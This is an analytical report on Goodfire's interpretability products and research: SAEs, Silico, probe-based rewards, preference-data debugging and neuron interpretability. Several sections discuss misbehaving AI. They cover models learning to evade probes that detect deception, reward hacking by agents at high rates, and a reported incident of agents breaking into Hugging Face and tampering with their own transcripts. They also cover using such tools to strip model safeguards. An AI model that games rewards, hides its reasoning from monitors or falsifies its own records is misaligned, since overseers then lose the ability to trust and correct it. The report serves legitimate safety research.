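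By then the test results also gave customers good reason to try prompts and probes before feature steering. Goodfire was earning its reputation from projects its researchers did for individual clients, such as Rakuten's filter and the Alzheimer's study. Closing a cheap public service to concentrate on that work was a reasonable business decision, and a company has no duty to run servers for academics at a loss.

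Goodfire had less excuse for not publishing the feature labels and a list of the highest activations. Publishing both would have cost almost nothing and let people repeat most of the published work. Goodfire had also encouraged researchers to depend on the API by releasing the SAEs in January 2025 with documentation and example notebooks for getting started through Ember. Researchers who followed these wrote code that no longer runs.

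Goodfire also seems to be releasing fewer free models than it used to. In September 2026 its Hugging Face page listed six, including an SAE for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and one for Evo 2. None had been updated since August 2025, though the company had added a dataset of activations in August 2026. Goodfire may be keeping its best tools for paying customers, or its researchers may have lost interest in SAEs of this kind. The 70B SAE had 55 recent downloads and the 8B one had 64, so demand was not large, though people who use Neuronpedia don't need to download anything.

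Goodfire also benefits from other organisations' openness. In September 2026, Ai2 reported that Goodfire had used Ai2's fully open training data and tools to trace a model's unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Outsiders could not do this if the model's developer kept the training data secret.

Free dictionaries from other sources had already made it harder to charge for features. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, with millions of features, in 2024, and *Llama Scope* added millions more that year for Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller of Ember's two models. Llama Scope's SAEs are an imperfect substitute for steering a chatbot because they come from the base model, before chat training, but they cover many layers, while Ember offered only one.

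The supply of free SAEs has kept growing. By June 2026, Neuronpedia listed Qwen Scope, which Alibaba had published for its Qwen models, along with SAEs that individual researchers had trained for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) describes a November 2026 study that used only free SAEs for two 27-billion-parameter models, loaded through a free software library.

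A model developer can afford to release an SAE for free more easily than an interpretability company. It already has the hardware and the model, and the SAE adds little to its research budget. Outsiders who study the model also find its faults and make it more popular. A company whose only product is interpretability has to recover the cost, and it can't charge much for an SAE when a similar one is free. It can still charge for running a model that customers can't run themselves, for features of a customer's private model, or for its researchers' time.

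Far fewer free SAEs are available for large models. Most of those on Neuronpedia are for models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the only one it offers for Llama 3.3 70B is Goodfire's, trained on layer 50. The resistance study steered at layer 33 but had to use directions learned at layer 50, because no SAE for layer 33 was available. The study lists this among its limitations. Training an SAE for that layer would mean running a great deal of text through a 70B model. Few academic groups can afford that, and Goodfire no longer has a public product to justify the expense.

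## Silico and paid tools for changing models in training, 2026

In April 2025, less than a year after its founding, Goodfire raised $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures. Goodfire called Ember its flagship platform in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* and said the money would help develop it. Anthropic also invested, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described interpretability as "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable.

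On 5 February 2026, the month Ember closed, Goodfire announced that it had raised another $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation. B Capital, which had joined the earlier round, led this one. Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026) lists Salesforce Ventures and former Google head Eric Schmidt among the new investors. It doesn't name Anthropic, though the list ends with "and others". Torrence's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B* puts the company's total funding at $209 million.

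Goodfire wanted to use this money to influence what models learn during training, whereas Ember had changed models while they ran. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire described a "model design environment", a platform it already used for its own research and with customers, and said it was beginning to put more effort into training.

### Intentional design

McGrath set out the plan in an essay published the same day, Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again, and they find out only at the end what the model has learned. McGrath wants them to see what each piece of data would teach the model and choose which parts it should learn, an approach he calls intentional design.

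His example is a text in which a model does simple mathematics while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at mathematics and also makes it always talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire gave each SAE feature a score:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_i(t)\,(d_i \cdot g_t).$$

$T$ is the number of tokens, $h_i(t)$ is the activation of feature $i$ at token $t$, and $d_i$ is the feature's direction. $g_t$ is the gradient at token $t$, which measures how changes to the residual stream would affect the training loss. A feature gets a large score if it is active on the text and the loss is sensitive to its direction. The list for the pirate text also included features for encouraging language and for sentences starting with "So", which are unrelated to either lesson.

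McGrath says that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the text still rewards pirate speech and the model finds another way to represent it. He concludes that a method should not "fight" gradient descent, and says that algorithms exist which avoid this, though the essay doesn't specify one. He concedes that a developer could solve this toy problem by rewriting the mathematics in ordinary English, but he hopes for a way to do this for every example without writing new data.

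### Using a model's activations as a reward

Goodfire's first large demonstration addressed hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Scoring takes little compute when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics. Checking a long answer about history takes much more, because a strong language model has to search the web for each claim.

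*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of that checking with probes, which read signals from a model's activations. Activations often carry information about whether a claim is true, even when the model's outputs don't reflect it accurately. The "features" in the title are these signals, not entries in an SAE's dictionary.

The team first had Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, answer questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as law and biology. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro marked every checkable claim in the answers and used web search to check it. They used these labels to train two probes on Gemma's activations. One finds where a claim starts and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false.

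When the second probe flags a claim, the system opens a separate context and asks Gemma to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's verdicts, score the retractions and corrections. The system multiplies this score by the original Gemma's ratings for legibility and staying on topic, so a correction that scores well with the probe but makes no sense gets little reward. Retracting is easier than correcting, so the team added a constraint that pushed the model towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. Training ran for 360 steps.

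The finished system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. For every 100 hallucinations in the original answers, the trained model made 10 fewer on its own, and the system corrected or retracted another 13. It prevented 35 more by inserting the corrections into the answer as Gemma was writing it, which improved the text that followed.

The 58% reduction therefore comes from running the model with its probes, which also chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Someone who downloaded only the trained weights would get the 10% reduction. The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, already achieved a reduction of about 31%, so training and the extra attempts seem to account for a little under half of the 58%.

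The probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and about 15% of the claims they flagged were not hallucinations. The model handled 42% of the hallucinations they caught badly. Gemini also graded the final results, so the system may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes without this lowering its scores, though the team checked many of the labels by hand.

The trained model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it did not improve its score by saying less. The count was 59.1 with corrections inserted. On ten standard benchmarks, nine scores stayed within a point of the original, and MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Goodfire slightly overstates this result on its home page, where it advertises "no degradation in standard benchmarks".

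Prasad and colleagues estimated that using Gemini with web search to score the first 300 steps would have cost $344,064. Using their probes cost $3,818 in computing, about one ninetieth as much. That figure apparently leaves out the cost of the Gemini labels needed to train the probes, and Gemini with web search was about the most expensive judge they could have chosen for the comparison.

Gemma itself would have been the cheapest judge. When the team had Gemma rate its own corrections from 1 to 10 and picked the highest-rated of 256, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points lower than when they used the probes to pick. This is better evidence for the method than the cost comparison, because both approaches used the same model and the same corrections. Rakuten's filter had similarly shown that Llama's activations contained information that prompting could not extract.

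### Reading the data before training

Goodfire's next method examines a dataset before anyone trains on it. Developers often shape a chatbot's behaviour with preference data, which pairs two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. A popular technique called direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the model more likely to write answers like the preferred ones. The model can also learn other traits the preferred answers happen to share, such as emojis or flattery.

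In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) ran both answers in each preference pair through a model with an SAE attached, then used statistical tests to find features that separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones. These features predict what training will strengthen or weaken. Goodfire announced the work on 11 June 2026 in *Predictive Data Debugging*, and reported that the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in what models learned (R² of 0.9).

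The main test used Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 had built for its Olmo models. DPO on Dolci improved models' general performance but made them more willing to answer harmful requests. Goodfire used the features to find pairs in which the user had disguised such a request as fiction and the preferred answer complied. After Goodfire corrected for these pairs, the model refused such requests again, and its performance still improved by a similar amount.

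A developer might never have tested for the other problems. DPO increased flattery only in reply to profound-sounding nonsense about physics, so an ordinary test of flattery showed almost no change. A cluster of fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond taught the model to write more such stories. On sensitive topics, the model started giving many more links, nearly all of them invented.

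Repairing these faults was harder than finding them. Goodfire could only partly reduce the invented links and the flattery about physics.

Bhalla and colleagues explain their repairs with a standard result about training with rewards. If $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the best possible model after training is

$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right),$$

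where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a plain answer or the same answer with emojis, and $\beta$ is 1. If the plain answer has a reward of 1 and the emoji version has 2, training makes the emoji version $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely, which raises its share from 50% to 73%.

Reward shaping subtracts a score for the unwanted concept from the reward. In this example, subtracting 1 from the emoji version's reward makes the rewards equal, and the emoji version's share stays at 50%. Data filtering removes the examples that reward emojis. The two other methods push the model towards emojis during training, either by steering its activations or by asking for emojis in the prompt. The model then produces emojis without any change to its weights, so training does less to teach them. When training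 ends, the developer removes the steering or the prompt.

To test the repairs, the team rewrote 5% of the training data to mention goblins, and the resulting model mentioned them in about half its answers. All four methods reduced this substantially. They also worked on traits such as formality and overconfidence, though deleting individual tokens was less reliable when a trait was spread throughout the text. The team had built a direction for each trait from a separate set of examples, so these tests are better evidence that the methods can remove a known trait than that they can find an unknown one.

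Discussing these results in August on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Daniel Balsam, said that filtering and reward shaping had roughly the same benefits and collateral damage. If so, the diagnosis would be the part worth paying for, and many customers would do best to delete the bad examples, which requires no changes to their training software.

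There are also ways to get a diagnosis without an SAE. In April 2026, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* described using probes to trace harmful compliance in an older Olmo model to particular training examples. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) proposed an even simpler method, which averages a model's representations of a candidate dataset and adds the result to the untrained model's activations to see what biases appear.

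Goodfire's own study benefited from Ai2's open data. Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, told Ai2 that the team could also change one part of the training process and measure the effect against official Olmo checkpoints.

### Can a model learn to hide from its probes?

Goodfire's essay drew criticism within a day on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Benson (2026), in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, asked whether the company was using what critics call "the most forbidden technique". Suppose a probe detects deceptive reasoning, and a developer penalises the model whenever the probe fires. The model can avoid the penalty by being honest, or by representing deception in a way the probe misses. In the second case, the developer ends up with a deceptive model that the probe classifies as honest.

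Many researchers would therefore keep interpretability out of training and use it only to check finished models. In another LessWrong thread, *themanxloiner's shortform* (2026), one critic predicted that Goodfire would make interpretability harder overall because its business was to measure misalignment and then train against the measurement. The critic also said that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret, and that this made it hard to trust the company to respond reasonably to evidence of the risks. McGrath replied that Goodfire's default paperwork no longer included such agreements.

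McGrath accepts that simple versions of the technique fail. His main defence is that the reward probes in the hallucination work ran on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which read the text written by the model in training. Changes to the trained model's activations could therefore affect the reward only by changing its text. The model might still have learned to write corrections that the probes wrongly rewarded, as sometimes happens with any automatic judge, but the reward did not directly encourage it to hide anything in its activations.

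Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 corrections, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's, and the success rates were essentially the same. They concluded that in this case learning the behaviour was easier than learning to evade the probes, but said longer training might change this.

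That is evidence against the claim that such training always ruins a probe, but it covers an easy case, because a model can always earn the reward honestly by retracting uncertain statements. Evading a probe can increase a model's reward much more when cheating on a programming test earns higher marks. Goodfire worked on probes for that kind of reward hacking later in the year.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He argued that training tends to take the easiest path, so a probe only has to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn. He was more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, because this might eventually produce a model that no probe can read. If the probe stayed frozen during training, he thought researchers could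 probably train a new one afterwards, though he stressed that nobody knew.

Nanda also pointed out that developers already train on imperfect measures of behaviour, and he saw no reason in principle to treat internal measures differently. A commenter replied that researchers can still check a model's written reasoning and then its activations if training on behaviour goes wrong, but have nothing further to check if training on activations does. The commenter expected AI labs to adopt any useful technique unless someone had shown that it caused concealment, and noted that OpenAI had needed a whole paper to make that case about training on written reasoning.

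McGrath's answer is to use tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, during training and save slower ones, such as activation oracles and AI investigators, for the final check. He concedes that the tools might all share an assumption that training could break. In the LessWrong thread, he said he would not endorse using the technique in a risky setting, such as training a frontier model, without a strong solution to this problem. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) supports research on the general idea because human compassion seems to work in a similar way, but agrees with the critics about the straightforward version for language models.

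The Cognitive Revolution reported that by August, Balsam was calling the results of training against probes mixed, because models sometimes evaded the probe. He thought the method might hold up under DPO but fail during long reinforcement learning. Evasion is much less of a concern when filtering a dataset, because Goodfire reads the features once before training, so the model has no chance to adapt to them.

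### What Silico does and costs

Goodfire launched Silico on 30 April 2026 for people who train or fine-tune models. Its main component is an AI agent that does interpretability research. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, a user gives the agent a goal, and it plans experiments, runs them across several machines, monitors them and returns results the user can inspect. It can train probes and SAEs, test causes by intervening in the model, and trace behaviour to training data.

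A Silico user can start with a question, such as why a model fails on some inputs, and let the agent choose the method. Customers bring their own models, whereas Ember offered only two versions of Llama. Goodfire says on its product page that Silico works on all types of AI model, including scientific ones, and can look for problems such as undertraining or reliance on accidental patterns in the data.

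At first, customers had to request access to Silico. In May, Goodfire announced in *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* that it had passed an independent security audit, and it still told people interested in Silico to contact the company. The audit was useful for sales because customers have to trust Silico with a private model and often with private data. By August, the research firm Verdantix listed a version that individual researchers could download for macOS and another that companies could run on their own infrastructure.

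Silico then cost $1,000 per seat per month. Balsam said this bought enough credits for five to ten autonomous experiments a week, which works out at roughly $23 to $46 each. Users could exchange credits for time on Goodfire's chips or connect their own cluster. Goodfire offered a 50% discount for the first two months, and grants for researchers in life sciences and AI safety.

Goodfire's research contracts, in which its engineers work directly with a customer, can easily reach seven figures, according to The Cognitive Revolution. A Silico seat costs about $12,000 a year. Balsam did not expect Silico to replace the contracts, because he thought Goodfire's own staff would get more out of the tool than anyone else. He also said the company wasn't yet making significant money from individual subscriptions.

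A subscription solves one of Ember's problems because it brings in money even when users aren't using the product. At its 2025 prices, Ember had to process about 526 million tokens on the 70B model to earn as much as one Silico seat brings in each month.

Most of the evidence about how well Silico works comes from Goodfire. Balsam described a one-day internal hackathon that produced, among other things, classifiers to detect biological risks in protein models and an audio model that was the best for its size. Outside users included Baseten, which was trying to reduce the memory models need while they run, and Prime Intellect, which was automating parts of training. Another user had a reinforcement learning run collapse until the model began every output with the same token, and rescued it by editing the model's weights instead of restarting the run. These anecdotes are promising, but nobody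 had published a comparison of Silico with a competent researcher or another agent on the same problems.

That comparison would matter to a buyer because general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can also write interpretability experiments, using free software and free SAEs. Balsam argued that Silico adds infrastructure for models with up to a trillion parameters, instructions written by experienced researchers, an interface for checking where each result came from, and the ability to stay on track during long projects. The infrastructure is probably the hardest of these to copy. Silico's agent ran only on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the competing agents.

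Silico could also help someone remove a model's safeguards. Goodfire screens requests with a language model and activation monitors. Balsam said the hard part was deciding when to intervene without blocking legitimate science. He thought removing refusals from an 8-billion-parameter model harmed nobody, but doing the same to an agent with trillions of parameters and access to a computing cluster posed a different class of risk.

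### Who is the customer?

The LessWrong critics assumed that Goodfire would sell its training methods to the largest AI labs, since they saw no other way to justify its $1.25 billion valuation. McGrath called this highly unlikely because there are very few such labs and each would want exclusive rights. He argued that a deal large enough to make up for exclusivity would give the lab a strong incentive to develop the technique itself, and that Goodfire could hardly install it without revealing how it worked. He did not rule out selling the labs monitoring tools or, eventually, a training method that had passed strict tests. One critic replied that a lab could simply buy the company.

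Nanda agreed that the labs would make poor customers. He guessed that none would pay more than about $25 million for something it could rediscover, and suggested selling instead to companies that fine-tune open models, since there are more of them and they have less expertise than the labs. He noted that none of the work he had seen Goodfire do for real customers involved training on interpretability signals. Silico's early users match the customers he suggested fairly well. OpenAI announced an agreement with Goodfire in November 2026, but it was for assessing OpenAI's models.

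Guide Labs, another company in this market, builds models that are meant to be interpretable from the start. Customers would have to adopt a new model to benefit, which is a lot to ask of a company that has already spent heavily on its own. Silico lets customers keep their existing models, but those models weren't designed to be interpretable.

It is unclear whether new customers could still buy Silico at the end of 2026. Goodfire's website listed the product and had a pricing page in September, but both were gone by 11 November. Goodfire may have stopped selling subscriptions, gone back to arranging access privately as it had in May, or just reorganised its site.

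## From learned features back to neurons and probes, autumn 2026

Goodfire built its first products on SAE features, but during 2026 its researchers turned to other ways of interpreting models. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution interview about intentional design, Balsam and McGrath explained a shift from SAEs to the geometry of a model's activations. Between September and November, the company published probes for detecting models that cheat, then argued in two pieces that researchers can study a model's own neurons without first training an SAE.

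### Probes that detect cheating

Reward hacking means earning a reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task, for example by stealing the answer key or exploiting a bug in the grader. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) tested three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs.

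The rates may be so high partly because the team defines hacking broadly. Its definition includes copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which a programmer can do without cheating.

The team took a difference in means on simple, synthetic code examples to find a direction in the models' activations that accompanies this behaviour. To check what the direction represents, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use. Another was about a machine-learning system that hid information in an image so it could cheat later. Neither passage has much to do with the code examples, which is good evidence that the direction represents something broader than bad code. The passages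 are weaker evidence that the direction separates a model that is cheating from one that is reading or thinking about cheating.

Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning. The second claim matters because that reasoning can be incomplete. Goodfire cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

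The other argument for probes is that they cost less to run. If a model's residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, a linear probe needs 8,192 multiplications per token, using activations the model has already computed. A judge with 30 billion parameters needs roughly 30 billion multiplications per token. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. If each transcript had 2,000 tokens and a language model cost one dollar per million tokens, reading them all once would cost about $960,000, and agents' transcripts are often much longer.

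A monitor's value also depends on its false alarm rate and on how common hacking is. Suppose a probe catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs (invented figures). If half of 1,000 runs contain a hack, it raises 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones. If only 1% contain a hack, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so most alarms are false. A probe that looks excellent on benchmarks where hacks are common could waste a lot of time in ordinary use.

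A probe is also unnecessary in some settings. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* covers hacks that a program can already recognise from the output. The hacks that emerged in reinforcement learning were often crude and obvious. The model almost never produced the subtler ones, where a probe would have helped most, so training had no chance to reward them. Goodfire's agents work on longer, messier tasks, where a simple check of the output is less likely to be enough.

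Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause runs and to find broken tasks that can only be passed by cheating. Repairing a broken task doesn't train the model against the probe, so it largely avoids the risk of teaching the model to evade the probe. Other groups can build such monitors too. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) had already proposed detecting reward hacking in fine-tuned models from their activations as they generate text.

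### The case against superposition

At OpenAI, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found some of the best-known evidence for superposition, the problem that SAEs were meant to solve. Cammarata later started the company's project on explaining neurons automatically. In October 2026, by then at Goodfire, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the evidence.

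If superposition is right, a network with more concepts than neurons groups concepts on a neuron because they don't interfere with each other. Many other groupings would have worked about as well, so knowing what a neuron responds to reveals little. Cammarata thinks most neurons instead grow from one concept into neighbouring ones, which he calls recursive generalisation. In his example from a language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

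He re-examined the famous neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), he found that it detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Fox faces and some rising flames also activate it, and soft, rounded shapes tend to suppress it.

Another classic example was a circuit in which information about cars seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. The original interpretation was that the network stored the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit that could do the recovering. This is a serious objection, because a model gains nothing from storing a concept in a combination of neurons if it never retrieves it.

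In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a network with a more modern design, ConvNeXt, on the same data and at about the same size, and found that 99% to 100% of its last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He concludes that flaws in the old design made its later layers overflow, and that weak tools for visualising neurons made them seem even harder to interpret.

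He also varied the network's size over a 300-fold range. All the versions were broadly interpretable, and in the smaller ones a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car. He then cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained it. Neurons for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed loops, replaced those that had detected curves at particular angles. If a shortage of neurons forces a network to mix unrelated concepts, that mixing should have appeared in this layer.

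These results are good evidence about one kind of vision model, but InceptionV1 sorts images into about a thousand categories, and a language model has to deal with far more. Another objection comes from *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which describes using SAEs to find curve detectors that were missing from the model's neurons. Curve detectors are in the early layers, so an overflow in the late layers can't explain why they were missing. Cammarata could reply that two neurons for neighbouring angles together represent the angle between them, which is not an arbitrary mixture. But someone reading the neurons one at a time would still miss that angle.

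Cammarata's team made a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. They counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, as Transluce had done in 2024, and called each side a pole. About 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. OpenAI's 2023 project had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria all differed, so nobody can say how much of the increase comes from better models.

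Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends heavily on definitions. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that counts as one job depends on how weak an activation to include. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the team's tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and advises readers not to rely too heavily on any single score.

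A blind test gives firmer evidence because it is much harder than recognising old examples. One AI agent studied a neuron and described it. Another agent, which saw only the description, wrote new texts that should activate the neuron and similar texts that should not. DeepTech深科技 reports the results for 200 randomly chosen neurons. Among the descriptions that could be tested, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, and 11% of the texts meant not to activate it did so by mistake.

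### How far the neurons explain the model

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small groups of neurons called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers asked whether only a few neurons matter at a time, whether each neuron has only a few roles, and whether a short description can predict its behaviour.

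*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes an experiment that kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and switched off the other 92.2% on each pass through the model. The experiment left the shared expert, which is always on, intact. The model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. In a model with 40 layers, keeping 320 neurons per layer would still leave 12,800 neurons in the chosen experts active for each token.

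Whether 2.9% is small depends on the yardstick. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, used the same one as McGrath, which converts a rise in loss into lost training compute, and Leo Gao, who worked on SAEs at OpenAI, agreed. If loss is again proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a rise of 2.9% puts the model level with one trained on

$$1.029^{-1/0.05} = 1.029^{-20} \approx 0.56$$

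of the compute. The exponent is only an assumption for Qwen, but "modest", the researchers' word for the effect, looks a little generous.

SAEs did much worse by the same measure. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of 2024 at a single layer typically left a model performing like one trained on less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tigges and colleagues removed neurons in every layer at once and lost far less performance. The comparison somewhat favors neurons, because an SAE replaces everything in the residual stream at its layer, while removing neurons leaves the rest of the stream untouched.

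The result also depends on the model. inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each one needed to stay within the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which don't use a mixture of experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, still well above Qwen's 7.8%. But the largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so anyone explaining one of its predictions has many more neurons to examine.

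To find a neuron's roles, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove it on a given occasion and which later ones used its output. They then grouped similar occasions into what they call modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that was far more important than the others. For example, one neuron's main mode was for Colorado, but it also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

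A neuron's effect on a model's output can show what seemingly unrelated inputs have in common. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Transluce's description of the neuron covers only when it is active and doesn't mention John.

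Some of this consistency is automatic, because a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. The more informative result is that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, as critics of the neuron approach had said, but the neurons involved usually represent something related to the fact.

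Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to write the neuron descriptions, then scored them in several ways. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because random text is usually about something else. Agents could also use the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

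The most demanding test was simulation. The researchers switched off a neuron, which worsened the model's predictions, then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the neuron's description. This recovered 73% of what a perfect simulation would have recovered. For example, if switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and a perfect simulation would lower it by 0.008, simulation from the description would lower it by about 0.0058. This measure is better than Transluce's correlation because it gives most weight to the activations that most affect the model's predictions, but it covers only roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range.

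Gao suggested in 2024 that an explanation of an SAE feature should be both necessary and sufficient for the feature to be active, and the same standard suits neurons. In the blind test on 200 neurons, about a quarter of the texts that fit a description didn't activate the neuron strongly, so the descriptions weren't always sufficient. They weren't always necessary either, since 11% of near misses did activate the neuron.

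### What would settle it

Some researchers thought the essay's enthusiastic reception online was excessive. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an article in MIT Technology Review that collected their views. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay makes the field look further along than it is.

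Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. Someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still not know how thousands of them together determine whether a model lies to a user. Cammarata says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Another objection concerns the text Goodfire studied. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the research is meant to anticipate surprising behaviour, so an explanation that works on ordinary text proves little. The post proposes testing neuron descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish, strange tokens that make models malfunction, system prompts, and patterns that a model can only learn from the prompt. It also raises the question of whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Some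 of the other methods for explaining activations had already done poorly in that comparison.

A capable agent might also find a theme in anything. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several interpretability methods, including probes and SAEs, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to human emotions. Tigges and colleagues included random directions among their baselines, and running the whole procedure on an untrained copy of Qwen would be a further check. If the agents' descriptions scored nearly as well there, the 95% would mean very little.

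The two sides may be arguing about superposition in different parts of the model. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, where a neuron responds to unrelated things, from superposition, where a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream has much more need for compression, and she thinks superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. She also points out that a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into parts found fewer working parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

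Elhage and colleagues' arithmetic supports her first point. If a hundred times as many neurons have written to the residual stream as it has dimensions, their output vectors can't all be at right angles to one another, however clear each neuron's meaning is. Ember's SAEs read the residual stream, so Cammarata could be right about neurons without showing that Ember's SAE features were an illusion.

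Goodfire could make its case much stronger by using neurons to predict a failure that nobody had seen, in a model that outsiders chose, and then letting those outsiders test the prediction. Those who still believe in superposition among neurons need to find a circuit in a modern language model that stores a concept in a set of unrelated neurons, and show that a later neuron recovers it.

### Descriptions and agents as products

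Companies can decide what to buy before the theory is settled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on safety tasks, using a Claude agent or a simple search to choose the neurons without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models.

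For detection, training a probe is still the better choice for a company that can collect examples, as it was in the 2025 tests of SAEs. A company that can't collect them may get a useful start from neurons. Steering with neurons saves the cost of training an SAE and matches other trained methods, but that doesn't mean it works better than a prompt.

The savings are larger for the provider, which would no longer have to train an SAE for each layer it wants to cover. The neurons in every layer are already part of the model, but the provider would have to pay to describe them. At the 4.6 cents per neuron that Transluce paid in 2024, describing five million neurons would cost $230,000, and using agents that run experiments on each neuron could cost a good deal more.

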